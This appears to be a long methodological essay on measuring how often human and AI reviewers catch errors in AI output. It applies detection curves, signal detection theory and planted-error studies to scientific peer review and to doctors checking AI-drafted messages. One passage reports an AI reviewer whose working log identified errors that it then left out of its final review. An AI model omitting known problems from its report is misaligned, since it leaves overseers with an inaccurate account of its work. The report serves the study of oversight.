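Researchers can run an AI reviewer on hundreds of errors in a day, so these tests include many more errors than the tests on people. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They describe their design as a dose-response test, the kind of test that the POD curve developed from. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant, and involved citations, numbers, mathematics or a general issue.

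A subtle numerical error changed the upper end of a range from 0.34 to 0.35 in a paper's abstract, while the body still gave 0.34. A clear one changed a claim of 290,000 galaxies to 29,000, and a blatant one changed a study of 14 small galaxies to a study of 140. Citation errors ranged from slightly misquoting a result to reversing the cited paper's conclusion.

Twelve AI reviewers read the altered papers. A panel of three AI models then decided whether each review had identified each error. For one paper, a human annotator also judged this without seeing the panel's decisions, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. The table gives the reviewers' average catch rates, excluding two small models that caught almost nothing. The bottom row is the plain average of the four rows above it.

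| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General issues | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |
| Average | 41% | 38% | 56% | 51% | 51% | 67% |

In every row, the AI reviewers caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. But the upward trend was statistically significant in only four of the eight combinations of field and error type: citation errors in both fields, and numerical and mathematical errors in machine learning. On average, the reviewers caught clear errors no more often than subtle ones.

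The main reason is how the researchers defined the levels for general issues. Their subtle errors included typos and repeated words, while their clear ones included a methods section that contradicted the results. As Zubeldia and colleagues explain, the typos were easier to spot. They call the levels "severity", but a typo is subtle only in that it does little damage. An axis that mixes harm with visibility can produce a curve that falls before it rises. In AFGROW, a curve like that is a warning that something is wrong with an inspection test.

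The levels also don't measure magnitude. Changing 290,000 to 29,000 and 14 to 140 are both tenfold errors, but one was labeled clear and the other blatant. A later test could replace these labels with measured sizes, at least for the numerical errors.

Severity labels also depend on who assigns them. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI judgements of 263 confirmed mistakes in published machine-learning papers. At least one of the two checkers, human or AI, called 100 of the mistakes substantive, but both did so for only 62. In a separate test, the AI checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors. The researchers deliberately varied how much expertise the errors required, but reported detection rates by error type instead: 67% for mathematics, 62% for tables and figures, 56% for text and 54% for cross-references.

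### What the AI results suggest about the shape of a curve

A curve averaged over many reviewers can be much flatter than any one reviewer's curve. Suppose half of a group catch every error above 2 points and none below, and the other half catch every error above 6 points and none below. Each reviewer's curve jumps from 0% to 100% at a single error size, but the group's curve stays at 50% from 2 to 6 points.

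Something like this may have happened in the audit. The AI reviewers' average catch rate for numerical errors in astrophysics rose from 54% to 72%, while the rate for one of them, GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt, rose from 42% to 100%. This was one of only three cases out of 92 that passed a strict test for a trend, so luck probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, the gentle slope for the teaching experts could come from averaging steeper curves for individual experts or for individual qualities such as pacing, though 26 errors are too few to check this.

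A curve can also level off well below 100%. In astrophysics, the AI reviewers caught only 24% of blatant citation errors, such as a reversed conclusion, which may look correct to a reviewer who has not opened the cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues' own AI reviewer, Skepthical, must retrieve the papers it checks. It caught 47% of all the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. For this type of error, access to the source made a larger difference than whether the error was subtle or blatant.

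Three levels are too few, though, to distinguish a true ceiling from a curve that is still rising slowly. Engineers would add larger flaws until the catch rate stopped changing, but it is hard to say what error would be larger than a reversed conclusion.

The audit's false-positive rates, which were below 10% for most of the systems, are not directly comparable with engineering data. The audit measured the share of a reviewer's objections that were wrong, whereas engineers measure the share of sound items that are wrongly flagged. If an AI reviewer raises 100 objections and four are wrong, its rate in the audit is 4%, whether the papers contained 200 correct statements or 20,000. To calculate the engineers' rate, an analyst would first have to decide what counts as one opportunity for a false call in a scientific paper.

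### Seven errors that no AI reviewer caught

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers but did not grade them by size. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

The seven missed errors were all omissions, which are hard to rank by size. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can be less sure that the researchers didn't run many analyses and publish only the ones that worked. None of the systems flagged its absence.

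If the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed the same error about 15 times in 100,000. It happened 7 times in 100. Some errors, like some cracks in the weld study, are hard for nearly every inspector to find. Combining different systems still helped, with the group catching 22 more errors than its best member, but running the same model three times added nothing.

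An overall catch rate also depends on which errors the researcher chose. Litvak's first set was so basic that the AI reviewers caught nearly everything, so Litvak replaced it with a harder one. The best system's score of 71 therefore reflects the difficulty of the second set as much as the system's ability. Engineers also choose the cracks for a hit/miss test, but they can report the cracks' lengths. Without a similar measure of size for errors, other researchers have no simple way to reproduce a set's difficulty.

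This test did not measure false calls either, because Litvak did not check how many of the comments that matched no planted error were correct. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, and the best one made 512 on the ten papers. Some of the difference between systems might therefore reflect how readily they comment.

### Why AI reviewers cannot stand in for people

AI reviewers have no single curve that could be applied to doctors, because their catch rates vary with the model and the instructions. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the astrophysics errors in the audit, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Longer instructions raised Claude Code's catch rate from 29% to 61% with the same model and tools. Newer models will probably have different rates.

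People and AI systems can also differ in what they find hard, as they did with fake product reviews. In one of the teaching videos, on cell division, the narrator said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, when they actually copy it before meiosis begins. Dong and colleagues' AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A hospital that relied on results from AI reviewers might expect its doctors to catch errors that they could not recognise.

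AI tests could still help researchers prepare a study of people. Litvak's discarded first set shows that a trial run can quickly reveal when errors are too easy, at least for an AI reviewer. Zubeldia and colleagues have released their planted errors and the lists of papers they used. Researchers could put some of those errors back into the papers, give the papers to human reviewers and see whether the same errors are hard for both people and AI.

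## What besides the size of an error decides whether it is caught?

A doctor can miss a tenfold dose error by skipping the paragraph it is in, losing concentration near the end of a shift, or not knowing the drug, and would miss a larger error in the same way. Catch rates also depend on how readily reviewers object. A doctor who queries every unfamiliar dose will catch more errors than an equally skilled colleague who queries only doses that look impossible, but will also waste more time on correct doses.

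### Curves that stop short of 100%

The usual POD curve rises from 0 to 1. Analysts can let it start higher and stop lower by adding two parameters:

POD(*x*) = α + (β − α)*F*(*x*).

Here *F*(*x*) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, such as the logit. The floor, α, is the POD of the smallest errors. It can be above zero because reviewers sometimes object for no good reason to a passage that happens to contain an error. The ceiling, β, is the POD that the curve approaches for the largest errors. If doctors skip 15% of passages regardless of their content, β is 0.85. They then miss at least 15% of errors of any size, so a90 does not exist.

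Standard software may report an a90 anyway. On the example crack curve, with an a50 of 1 mm and a slope of 4, inspectors find 50% of 1 mm cracks, 94% of 2 mm cracks and 99.6% of 4 mm cracks. If they also skip 15% of sites at random, those figures fall to about 43%, 80% and 85%. An ordinary logit curve fitted to equal numbers of cracks of these three sizes has a slope of only 1.6 and an a90 of about 4.4 mm. An engineer who relied on this curve would expect inspectors to find 90% of 4.4 mm cracks and nearly all much larger ones, but they will never find more than 85% of cracks of any size.

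Too many hits on tiny flaws can also distort a curve. In a case from an appendix to the Department of Defense's handbook, the usual symmetrical curve gave individual inspectors an a90 of more than an inch, although they had found all 12 flaws larger than about 0.15 inch. Their many hits on small flaws had flattened the curve and lowered the estimated probability of detecting large ones.

An asymmetrical curve can solve this problem, but sometimes the hits on small flaws come from noise and the curve needs a floor. In another of the Department's examples, reinforcing straps in the structure sometimes produced a signal that inspectors could mistake for a crack, and some inspectors were better than others at telling the two apart. To decide whether a floor is justified, analysts fit the curve with and without one, then use a chi-square test on the two likelihoods to check whether the floor improves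 the fit by more than chance would explain.

The appendix has only one sentence on ceilings, which mentions that a similar model is possible. The advanced version of Statistical Engineering's software can fit a floor or a ceiling, but the standard version can't.

Ceilings are more familiar in psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. Psychophysicists fit the same kind of curve and call 1 − β the lapse rate. It is the share of trials on which a person gets even an obvious stimulus wrong, perhaps by blinking or pressing the wrong key. Researchers often estimate this rate along with the rest of the curve instead of assuming it is zero, because a few lapses on easy trials can make a steep curve look flat.

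The same curve, with a ceiling of 85%, can have different causes. If each doctor skips passages at random, a second, independent reading will reduce the share of large errors missed from 15% to about 2%. If all the doctors lack the same piece of knowledge, a second reading will not help.

### How much evidence a reviewer requires

In signal detection theory, one reviewer might catch more errors than another either because they are better at telling bad items from good ones (higher sensitivity) or because they need less evidence before objecting (a lower criterion).

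The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Sound items do this too, since a correct dose can look odd to a doctor who rarely prescribes the drug. In the simplest version, the evidence from sound items has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Errors of size *x* produce evidence with the same spread but a higher mean, *d*′(*x*) ("d-prime"), which measures the reviewer's sensitivity to errors of that size. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion, *k*. Then

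false-call rate = Φ(−*k*), and POD(*x*) = Φ(*d*′(*x*) − *k*).

A reviewer's criterion corresponds to the signal threshold in the signal-response analysis of an eddy-current test, but analysts have to infer the criterion from the catch rate and the false-call rate.

For example, the teaching experts who checked planted scores objected to 10% of sound scores. Since Φ(−1.28) is 0.10, *k* is 1.28. They caught 29% of the two-point errors. Since Φ(−0.55) is 0.29, *d*′ − 1.28 is −0.55, so *d*′ is about 0.73. The same calculation gives a *d*′ of 1.05 for three-point errors and 1.41 for four-point errors.

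These values rise by about 0.35 per point, and a straight line through them almost reaches zero at an error of zero points, as it should, because nobody can tell an error of size zero from a sound score. But with only three uncertain catch rates, this could be chance.

We can use the three sensitivities to estimate how the same experts would have done if they had been more or less willing to object. Only the 10% column in this table contains measured catch rates.

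| Size of error | *d*′ | POD with 2% false calls | POD with 10% false calls | POD with 20% false calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.73 | 9% | 29% | 45% |
| 3 points | 1.05 | 16% | 41% | 58% |
| 4 points | 1.41 | 26% | 55% | 71% |

If the experts had been just as skilled but had objected to only 2% of the sound scores (false calls), they would have caught about 26% of the largest errors instead of 55%. To catch 90% of those errors, they would have had to object to about 45% of the sound scores. A POD curve is therefore incomplete without its false-call rate. Two hospitals with equally able doctors might have very different curves, and a hospital could raise its curve by telling doctors to query more often.

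The analysts' choices also affect the criterion. If Dong and colleagues had counted an agreement rating of 3 out of 5 as an objection, along with ratings of 1 and 2, both the catch rate and the false-call rate would probably have been higher, even though the experts had done nothing differently. The ratings also provide a rough check on the model. Across all the planted errors, a catch rate of 44% and a false-call rate of 10% give a *d*′ of about 1.13. The model predicts that a planted score will receive a lower rating than a sound one Φ(1.13/√2), or about 79%, of the time. The measured figure was 77%.

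The experts caught 51% of undeserved praise and 40% of undeserved criticism. They may have found undeserved praise easier to recognise, or they may have been more willing to object to any high score, including deserved ones. To tell which, analysts would need separate false-call rates for high and low scores.

The model also treats the twelve experts as one person with a single criterion. If some objected often and others rarely, the pooled *d*′ is probably lower than a typical expert's. The calculated columns are estimates of how far the catch rate might move, and a hospital would have to test its doctors under each instruction to measure the actual change.

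### Hits, false calls and size in one picture

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-call rate as the criterion varies. The Department of Defense advises against using ROC curves for inspection.

The ROC curve does not account for how common flaws are. In the Department's example, inspectors examine 10,000 parts, of which 30 are defective. They detect 90% of the defective parts and make false calls on 10% of the sound ones. They find 27 of the 30 defects but also reject 997 sound parts, so fewer than 3% of their reports are correct. The inspection still looks good on the ROC curve. The Department argues that the method worked in the Second World War because most aircraft that radar operators detected flying in formation towards the English coast were hostile.

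The other objection is that a ROC curve does not include size as a variable. An engineer needs to know how the chance of detection changes as a crack grows, whereas a radar operator only needed to know whether a bomber was there. Small, medium and large cracks produce different signals, so a single ROC curve cannot describe them all.

The objection about prevalence applies equally to a POD curve, which also leaves out how common flaws are. With either curve, a hospital would need the AI system's error rate to predict how many of its doctors' objections to the system's output would be justified. The objection about size is stronger, but it rules out only a single ROC curve for all flaws, since analysts can draw a separate curve for each flaw size.

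In the table for the teaching experts, each column of catch rates is a POD curve, because the size of the error changes while the criterion stays the same, and each row is part of a ROC curve, because only the criterion changes. Engineers usually vary *x* in the formula Φ(*d*′(*x*) − *k*) and psychologists usually vary *k*, but a description of reviewers needs to include both.

### When errors are rare

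The Department of Defense treats detection and false-call rates as depending only on the test, not on how common flaws are. That is reasonable for an instrument with a fixed threshold, but people can change how much evidence they need before reporting a flaw when they learn that almost everything they check is sound.

Up to a point, they should. If a miss and a false call are equally costly and a share *p* of items contain errors, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

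*k* = *d*′/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d*′.

For a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2, the best criterion is 1 when half the items contain errors, which gives a catch rate of 84% and a false-call rate of 16%. When only 1% contain errors, the best criterion rises to about 3.3, where the reviewer makes almost no false calls but catches only about 10% of errors. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false call, however, the best criterion is 1 again. So a doctor who becomes reluctant to object because errors are rare is adjusting sensibly if the errors are trivial, but this reluctance is dangerous if they are fatal.

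Psychologists have studied how the rarity of targets affects detection mostly with visual searches. In an influential 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for targets in a task similar to screening baggage by X-ray. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did. Some misses in simple searches like this may be slips, because people who get used to answering "no" can press the key too fast. They often correct themselves if the experiment lets them.

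*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 40% to 60% of trials contained a target with one in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rarer, people's criterion for reporting a target was higher by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable difference from novices.

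The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones did, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues were also able to get usable data for fewer than half of the about 140 eligible comparisons they found.

Telling people after every trial whether their answer was right made the shift about one standard deviation larger than it was without feedback. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct, which may teach people to expect nothing. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead count more borderline items as targets when real ones become scarce. A doctor who signs AI-drafted letters seldom finds out which errors got through, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate the shift in hospitals.

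In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each planted case went to one of the fourteen radiologists who shared the work. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study.

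| | Cancers missed | False calls | *k* | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 0.84 | 1.37 |
| Laboratory session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 0.61 | 1.79 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The criterion was higher in normal work, as expected from the laboratory experiments, but sensitivity was also lower. If only the criterion had changed, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17%, not 30%. Perhaps the radiologists searched less thoroughly on an ordinary working day. The result could also be due to chance, because the difference in false calls was not statistically significant and the test included only 50 cancers. The two settings also differed in ways other than prevalence. Still, all six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work, so those seven were visible to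 people who expected to find them.

A type of target can be rare even when targets in general are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had the least practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. If the same pattern holds for discharge letters, doctors who correct an awkward sentence every day could still miss the one letter in a thousand that omits an allergy.

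The effect is hard to undo. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. It reports that only one attempt, short bursts of trials with many targets and with feedback, increased the detection of rare targets. These bursts also increased false calls, as a lower criterion would. A hospital could try something similar by giving doctors a short practice set full of errors before they review real letters, but it would have to count the extra queries as well as the extra errors caught.

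### How the AI system presents its answer

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, by Langer, Baum and Schlicker, applies this theory to people who supervise AI. It argues that oversight works only if people detect errors reliably and then intervene effectively, and it proposes measuring detection by sensitivity and response bias. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Detectability corresponds roughly to the horizontal axis of a reviewer curve. Both papers present frameworks rather than measurements, but two experiments from 2026 measured how an AI system's presentation can shift the criterion.

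In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested 290 people in the UK on word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants decided whether a given theme was present among them. One group worked alone. Three others received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group received the tools but no recommendation.

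Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme. Benk and Miller measured the criterion from the midpoint between the two distributions, as *k* − *d*′/2. The baseline was 1.16. A recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. If *d*′ were 1, the larger drop would raise the share of real themes accepted from about 25% to 37%, and the share of false themes accepted from about 5% to 9%. The group with tools but no recommendation did not differ significantly from people working alone, though they took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for the group with only a recommendation.

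People with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no effect on the criterion. That suggests expertise might not protect a doctor from a similar shift. However, Benk and Miller's participants were online volunteers solving puzzles. The experiment also measured how readily people accepted a theme, which is different from how readily a doctor checking a finished draft objects to an AI system's answer.

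Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied objections directly, but with AI reviewers. Five of them checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke exactly one requirement, and the AI reviewers could always see a customer review that exposed the problem. The researchers varied only the explanation of how the recommendation was reached, from none to a long list of checks. For the wrong recommendations, that list included a false statement that the broken requirement had been verified.

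The reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whichever account they received, so a confident account did not make them careless. But the longer accounts made them reject more correct recommendations. The average false-call rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from 58% to 96%, while two Claude models changed much less.

In about 60% of the mistaken rejections, the model said it could not tell which restaurant a customer review described. When the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant's name, the models stopped giving this reason and mistaken rejections fell sharply. In three of the five models, though, mistaken rejections still rose as the accounts became longer.

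Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the criterion, since *d*′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. That range is less certain than it looks because, when reviewers catch nearly everything, *d*′ depends heavily on whether they catch 99% or 99.9%, and on the correction that analysts apply to rates of exactly 100%. The increase in false calls is much clearer. A POD curve for these reviewers would have stayed almost flat near 100% with every type of account, so an analyst looking only at the curve would have seen no change. The researchers calculate that the extra caution from a detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false call.

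The results don't show how long accounts affect people, or what happens when the evidence against a recommendation is hard to find. A false statement that someone has already verified a dose might well stop a busy doctor from opening the record.

### How much the reviewer checks

When targets are rare, this affects how thoroughly people search as well as how they judge what they see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer. A searcher may therefore miss a target by stopping before seeing it, as well as by seeing it and dismissing it because of a higher criterion.

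Both influences fit into one formula. If a reviewer examines a share *s* of the output, and which parts they examine has nothing to do with where the errors are, then

POD(*x*) = *s*Φ(*d*′(*x*) − *k*), and the false-call rate is *s*Φ(−*k*).

POD rises from the false-call rate for the smallest errors towards a maximum of *s* for very large ones, as its second factor approaches 1. The teaching experts had to rate every score, so their *s* was probably close to 1. Doctors don't have to give a verdict on every line of a discharge letter, so their *s* may be lower.

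In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) measured how effort affects whether an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, catches errors. The reviewer checked short briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. A brief could contain one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up lines of the companies' accounts, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. For each fixed number of lookups, Lijo gave the reviewer 25 faulty briefs.

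| Lookups allowed | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The first lookup raised the chance of catching the error more than the later ones did, partly because the line the reviewer chose exposed the error about twice as often as a random line would have. Lijo fitted the curve 1 − e^(−*n*/3.1), where *n* is the number of lookups. It fits somewhat better than a straight line, but it gives 62% for three lookups, well above the 48% observed. With 25 briefs per level, the curve's shape remains uncertain.

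In a second test, the reviewer chose how many lookups to make. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours, and 12 of the 40 briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12. When they gave a rate of 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and caught only 3. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified raised this to 5. The errors were the same in all three cases, so their size cannot explain the difference. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so it missed errors only in briefs where it had not looked up a line that would have exposed them. In the formula, the false error rate lowered *s* and did not change *d*′ or *k*.

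The reviewer usually checked either everything or nothing, switching near the error rate at which a full check became worthwhile under its instructions. People may not do this arithmetic so literally, but they also have reasons to check less when errors are rare. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations must pay more to keep people vigilant as AI systems become more reliable, because more of the work is reading correct output. Their argument is about incentives and includes no measured catch rates.

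A hospital could estimate *s* separately by recording which parts of the patient's record its doctors open. If doctors miss a wrong dose without opening the list of medicines, making the error easier to recognise will not help. If they open the list and still miss the error, the problem is in sensitivity or the criterion, and the hospital can use the false-call rate to help tell which.

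## What data would a curve for reviewers need?

A hospital could estimate a curve for one narrow task, checking AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, using 24 doctors, 240 planted errors, 720 clean items and about 64 hours of reading. These numbers are illustrative, and a hospital would adjust them after a pilot.

### One task and one kind of error

A drafted reply can contain many kinds of error, from the wrong name in the greeting to a missed emergency, but this study covers only doses higher than the one in the patient's medication list. Each draft mentions exactly one dose, so each draft is one inspection site. The doctor sees the patient's message and the draft, and can open the medication list with a click.

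The horizontal axis, *x*, is the dose in the draft divided by the highest dose that doctors usually prescribe. If that maximum is 40 mg a day and the draft says 80 mg, *x* is 2. If the draft says 20 mg when the right dose is 5 mg, *x* is 0.5, and the wrong dose looks ordinary. A pharmacist looks up the usual maximum for each drug before the review starts. The analysts should also record the draft dose divided by the right dose. A dose of eight times the usual maximum is normally at least eight times the right dose, so either ratio could explain why doctors notice it.

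Next, the hospital has to find out which errors doctors catch only some of the time. Xia and colleagues did this for their weld images by simulating a block with 32 steps of different thickness. At each step they placed cracks ranging from obvious to invisible, then concentrated the test cracks around the limit of detection. The hospital can run a pilot with five doctors who will not take part in the main study. Suppose they catch about one error in ten when *x* is 0.5 and nine in ten when *x* is 6. The main study then has 180 errors between those values. It has another 60 between 8 and 16 to test whether the curve levels off below 100%.

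The 720 clean drafts follow the handbook's ratio of three sound sites to each flawed one. The 24 doctors are a random sample of those who answer patients' messages. Each reads 20 faulty drafts and 60 clean ones in random order, so two doctors read each draft. At two minutes a draft, this takes each doctor 160 minutes, which the hospital could split into two sessions. No doctor sees both the clean and faulty versions of a draft.

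The patients are fictional, and the drafts stay outside the hospital's live system. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends testing AI messaging tools on an isolated platform, because early versions might corrupt real records.

### What to record

The Department of Defense asks for a log of who inspected which specimen, in what order and when. A study of doctors needs a longer record because their responses have several parts. The record has one row for each reading of a draft, 1,920 in all.

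| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Draft and version | No. 417, planted error |
| Right dose, written dose, usual maximum | 20 mg, 80 mg, 40 mg |
| Value on the axis, *x* | 2 |
| Reviewer | Doctor 9 |
| Position in the session | 31st of 40 |
| Time spent on the draft | 74 seconds |
| Did the doctor open the medication list? | Yes |
| Did the doctor object to the draft? | Yes: "dose looks too high" |
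| Did the objection name the planted error? | Yes |
| Dose in the reply the doctor sent | 20 mg |

The position in the session shows whether doctors miss more errors as they tire. The time spent and the use of the medication list help show whether they checked the dose at all. The hospital should keep the full text of each objection and sent reply so that someone else can later code them by a different rule.

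### Noticing, locating and correcting

A doctor may feel that something is wrong with a draft without knowing what, or may notice that the dose is wrong and still send it, so the last three rows of the record give three different curves. This made-up table shows how they might look.

| Share of readings in which the doctor… | Clean drafts | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objected to the draft (noticing) | 12% | 20% | 60% | 97% |
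| named the dose as the problem (locating) | 2% | 10% | 52% | 95% |
| sent the right dose (correcting) | – | 8% | 45% | 80% |

The noticing curve is highest, partly because it counts objections that have nothing to do with the dose. Doctors object to 12% of clean drafts for reasons such as tone, and they object to some faulty drafts for similar reasons. The locating curve leaves out most of these accidental hits, so it is the best of the three for studying how *x* affects detection. Its false-call rate is 2%, the share of clean drafts in which doctors object to a correct dose.

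The correcting curve is the most informative about the patient's safety. In the example it reaches only 80% at *x* = 8, so the hospital would find an a90 for locating errors but none for correcting them. Some doctors might replace one wrong dose with another. Others might delete the dose and tell the patient to phone the pharmacy, which is safe but doesn't supply the right dose, so the hospital should count those replies separately.

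Reviewers sometimes notice an error but don't act on it. *ProReviewer* (2026), an AI reviewer for scientific papers, reported 27% of the errors in a test on 115 papers with one planted error each. Its working log showed that it had identified some of the other errors but left them out of the final review.

A reviewer can also correct an error without noticing it. A doctor who dislikes the draft may rewrite the whole reply from the medication list and remove the wrong dose without seeing it. Such heavy editing may be common. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors found that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing replies from scratch.

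### More errors or more reviewers?

The handbook's minimum for hit/miss data is 60 flawed sites. If errors of the same size differ in difficulty, as the cracks in the weld study did, a hospital would use its doctors' time poorly by writing only 60 errors and showing each one to many doctors, even though this would reduce the work of writing and checking good errors.

To see why, suppose for simplicity that all the planted errors have the same *x* and that doctors catch half of them. Suppose also that differences between errors account for 30% of the variance in the hit/miss results, differences between doctors for 5%, and chance for the other 65%. With *E* distinct errors, *R* reviewers and *N* readings in total, the standard error of the measured catch rate is

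√(0.5 × 0.5 × [0.30/*E* + 0.05/*R* + 0.65/*N*]).

| Distinct errors | Doctors | Doctors per error | Readings | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 8 | 480 | 4.6 |
| 120 | 24 | 4 | 480 | 3.9 |
| 240 | 24 | 2 | 480 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 48 | 16 | 960 | 4.1 |

Doubling the number of errors from 60 to 120 improves the estimate more than doubling the number of doctors does, and adds no reading time. With only 60 errors, the standard error could not fall below 3.5 points however many doctors took part, because the estimate would still depend on whether those 60 happened to be easy or hard to catch.

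Using 480 errors with one reader each would reduce the standard error slightly further, to 3.2 points. But the analysts could not distinguish an error that is hard to catch from one that a doctor missed by chance, or measure how often two doctors miss the same error. Two readings of each error are a reasonable compromise. The number of doctors also matters. If 12 doctors each read twice as many drafts, the standard error for 240 errors rises from 3.4 to 4.1 points.

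To fit the curve itself without overstating its precision, the analysts can add an effect for each error and each reviewer to the usual logit model:

ln[POD/(1 − POD)] = β₀ + β₁ ln *x* + (error effect) + (reviewer effect).

### Enough large errors to find a ceiling

Very large flaws contribute little to an ordinary POD curve, but they are the ones that reveal a ceiling.

Suppose doctors catch all *n* large errors. If their true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. (The 29-out-of-29 test is an exact version of this calculation.) With no misses among 30 large errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 60 errors, all caught, and lowering it to 1% takes 300.

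The study's 60 large errors could therefore show that the ceiling is at least about 95%, but only if doctors catch them all. Two doctors read each error, but *n* is still 60 because a second reading of the same error is not an independent trial. Misses could also cluster among careless doctors, so the hospital should spread the large errors evenly, with five for each doctor.

If the first readers miss 9 of the 60, the estimated ceiling is 85%, and the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 7% to 27%. Before calling this a ceiling, the analysts should check that doctors do no better when *x* is 16 than when it is 8.

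### When experts disagree about what is wrong

The study needs people to check its answer key, because the medication list may not show the right dose. For example, the patient's message might say that a specialist doubled the dose last week. The list would then be out of date, and a dose marked as wrong may be correct. People also need to check the study's clean drafts.

Material that is assumed to be free of errors often contains some. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 clinician-written notes from a public collection with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7. Planting an error can also fail. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact was still present somewhere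 else or the note no longer read naturally.

The rule for deciding what counts as an error can matter more than the material. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the same group audited notes from three commercial AI systems and used AI models to decide which suspected errors were real. With the same model, evidence and settings, changing the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

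The hospital should therefore write its rule before anyone judges a draft. For example, a dose could count as wrong if it differs from the medication list and nothing in the patient's message explains the difference. Two pharmacists then apply the rule separately to all 960 drafts, without knowing which ones contain planted errors. A written rule can greatly improve agreement. When Fox and colleagues asked two AI models to grade the importance of clinical details without a written rubric, their kappa was 0.18 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66, though the two comparisons did not use the same models or details.

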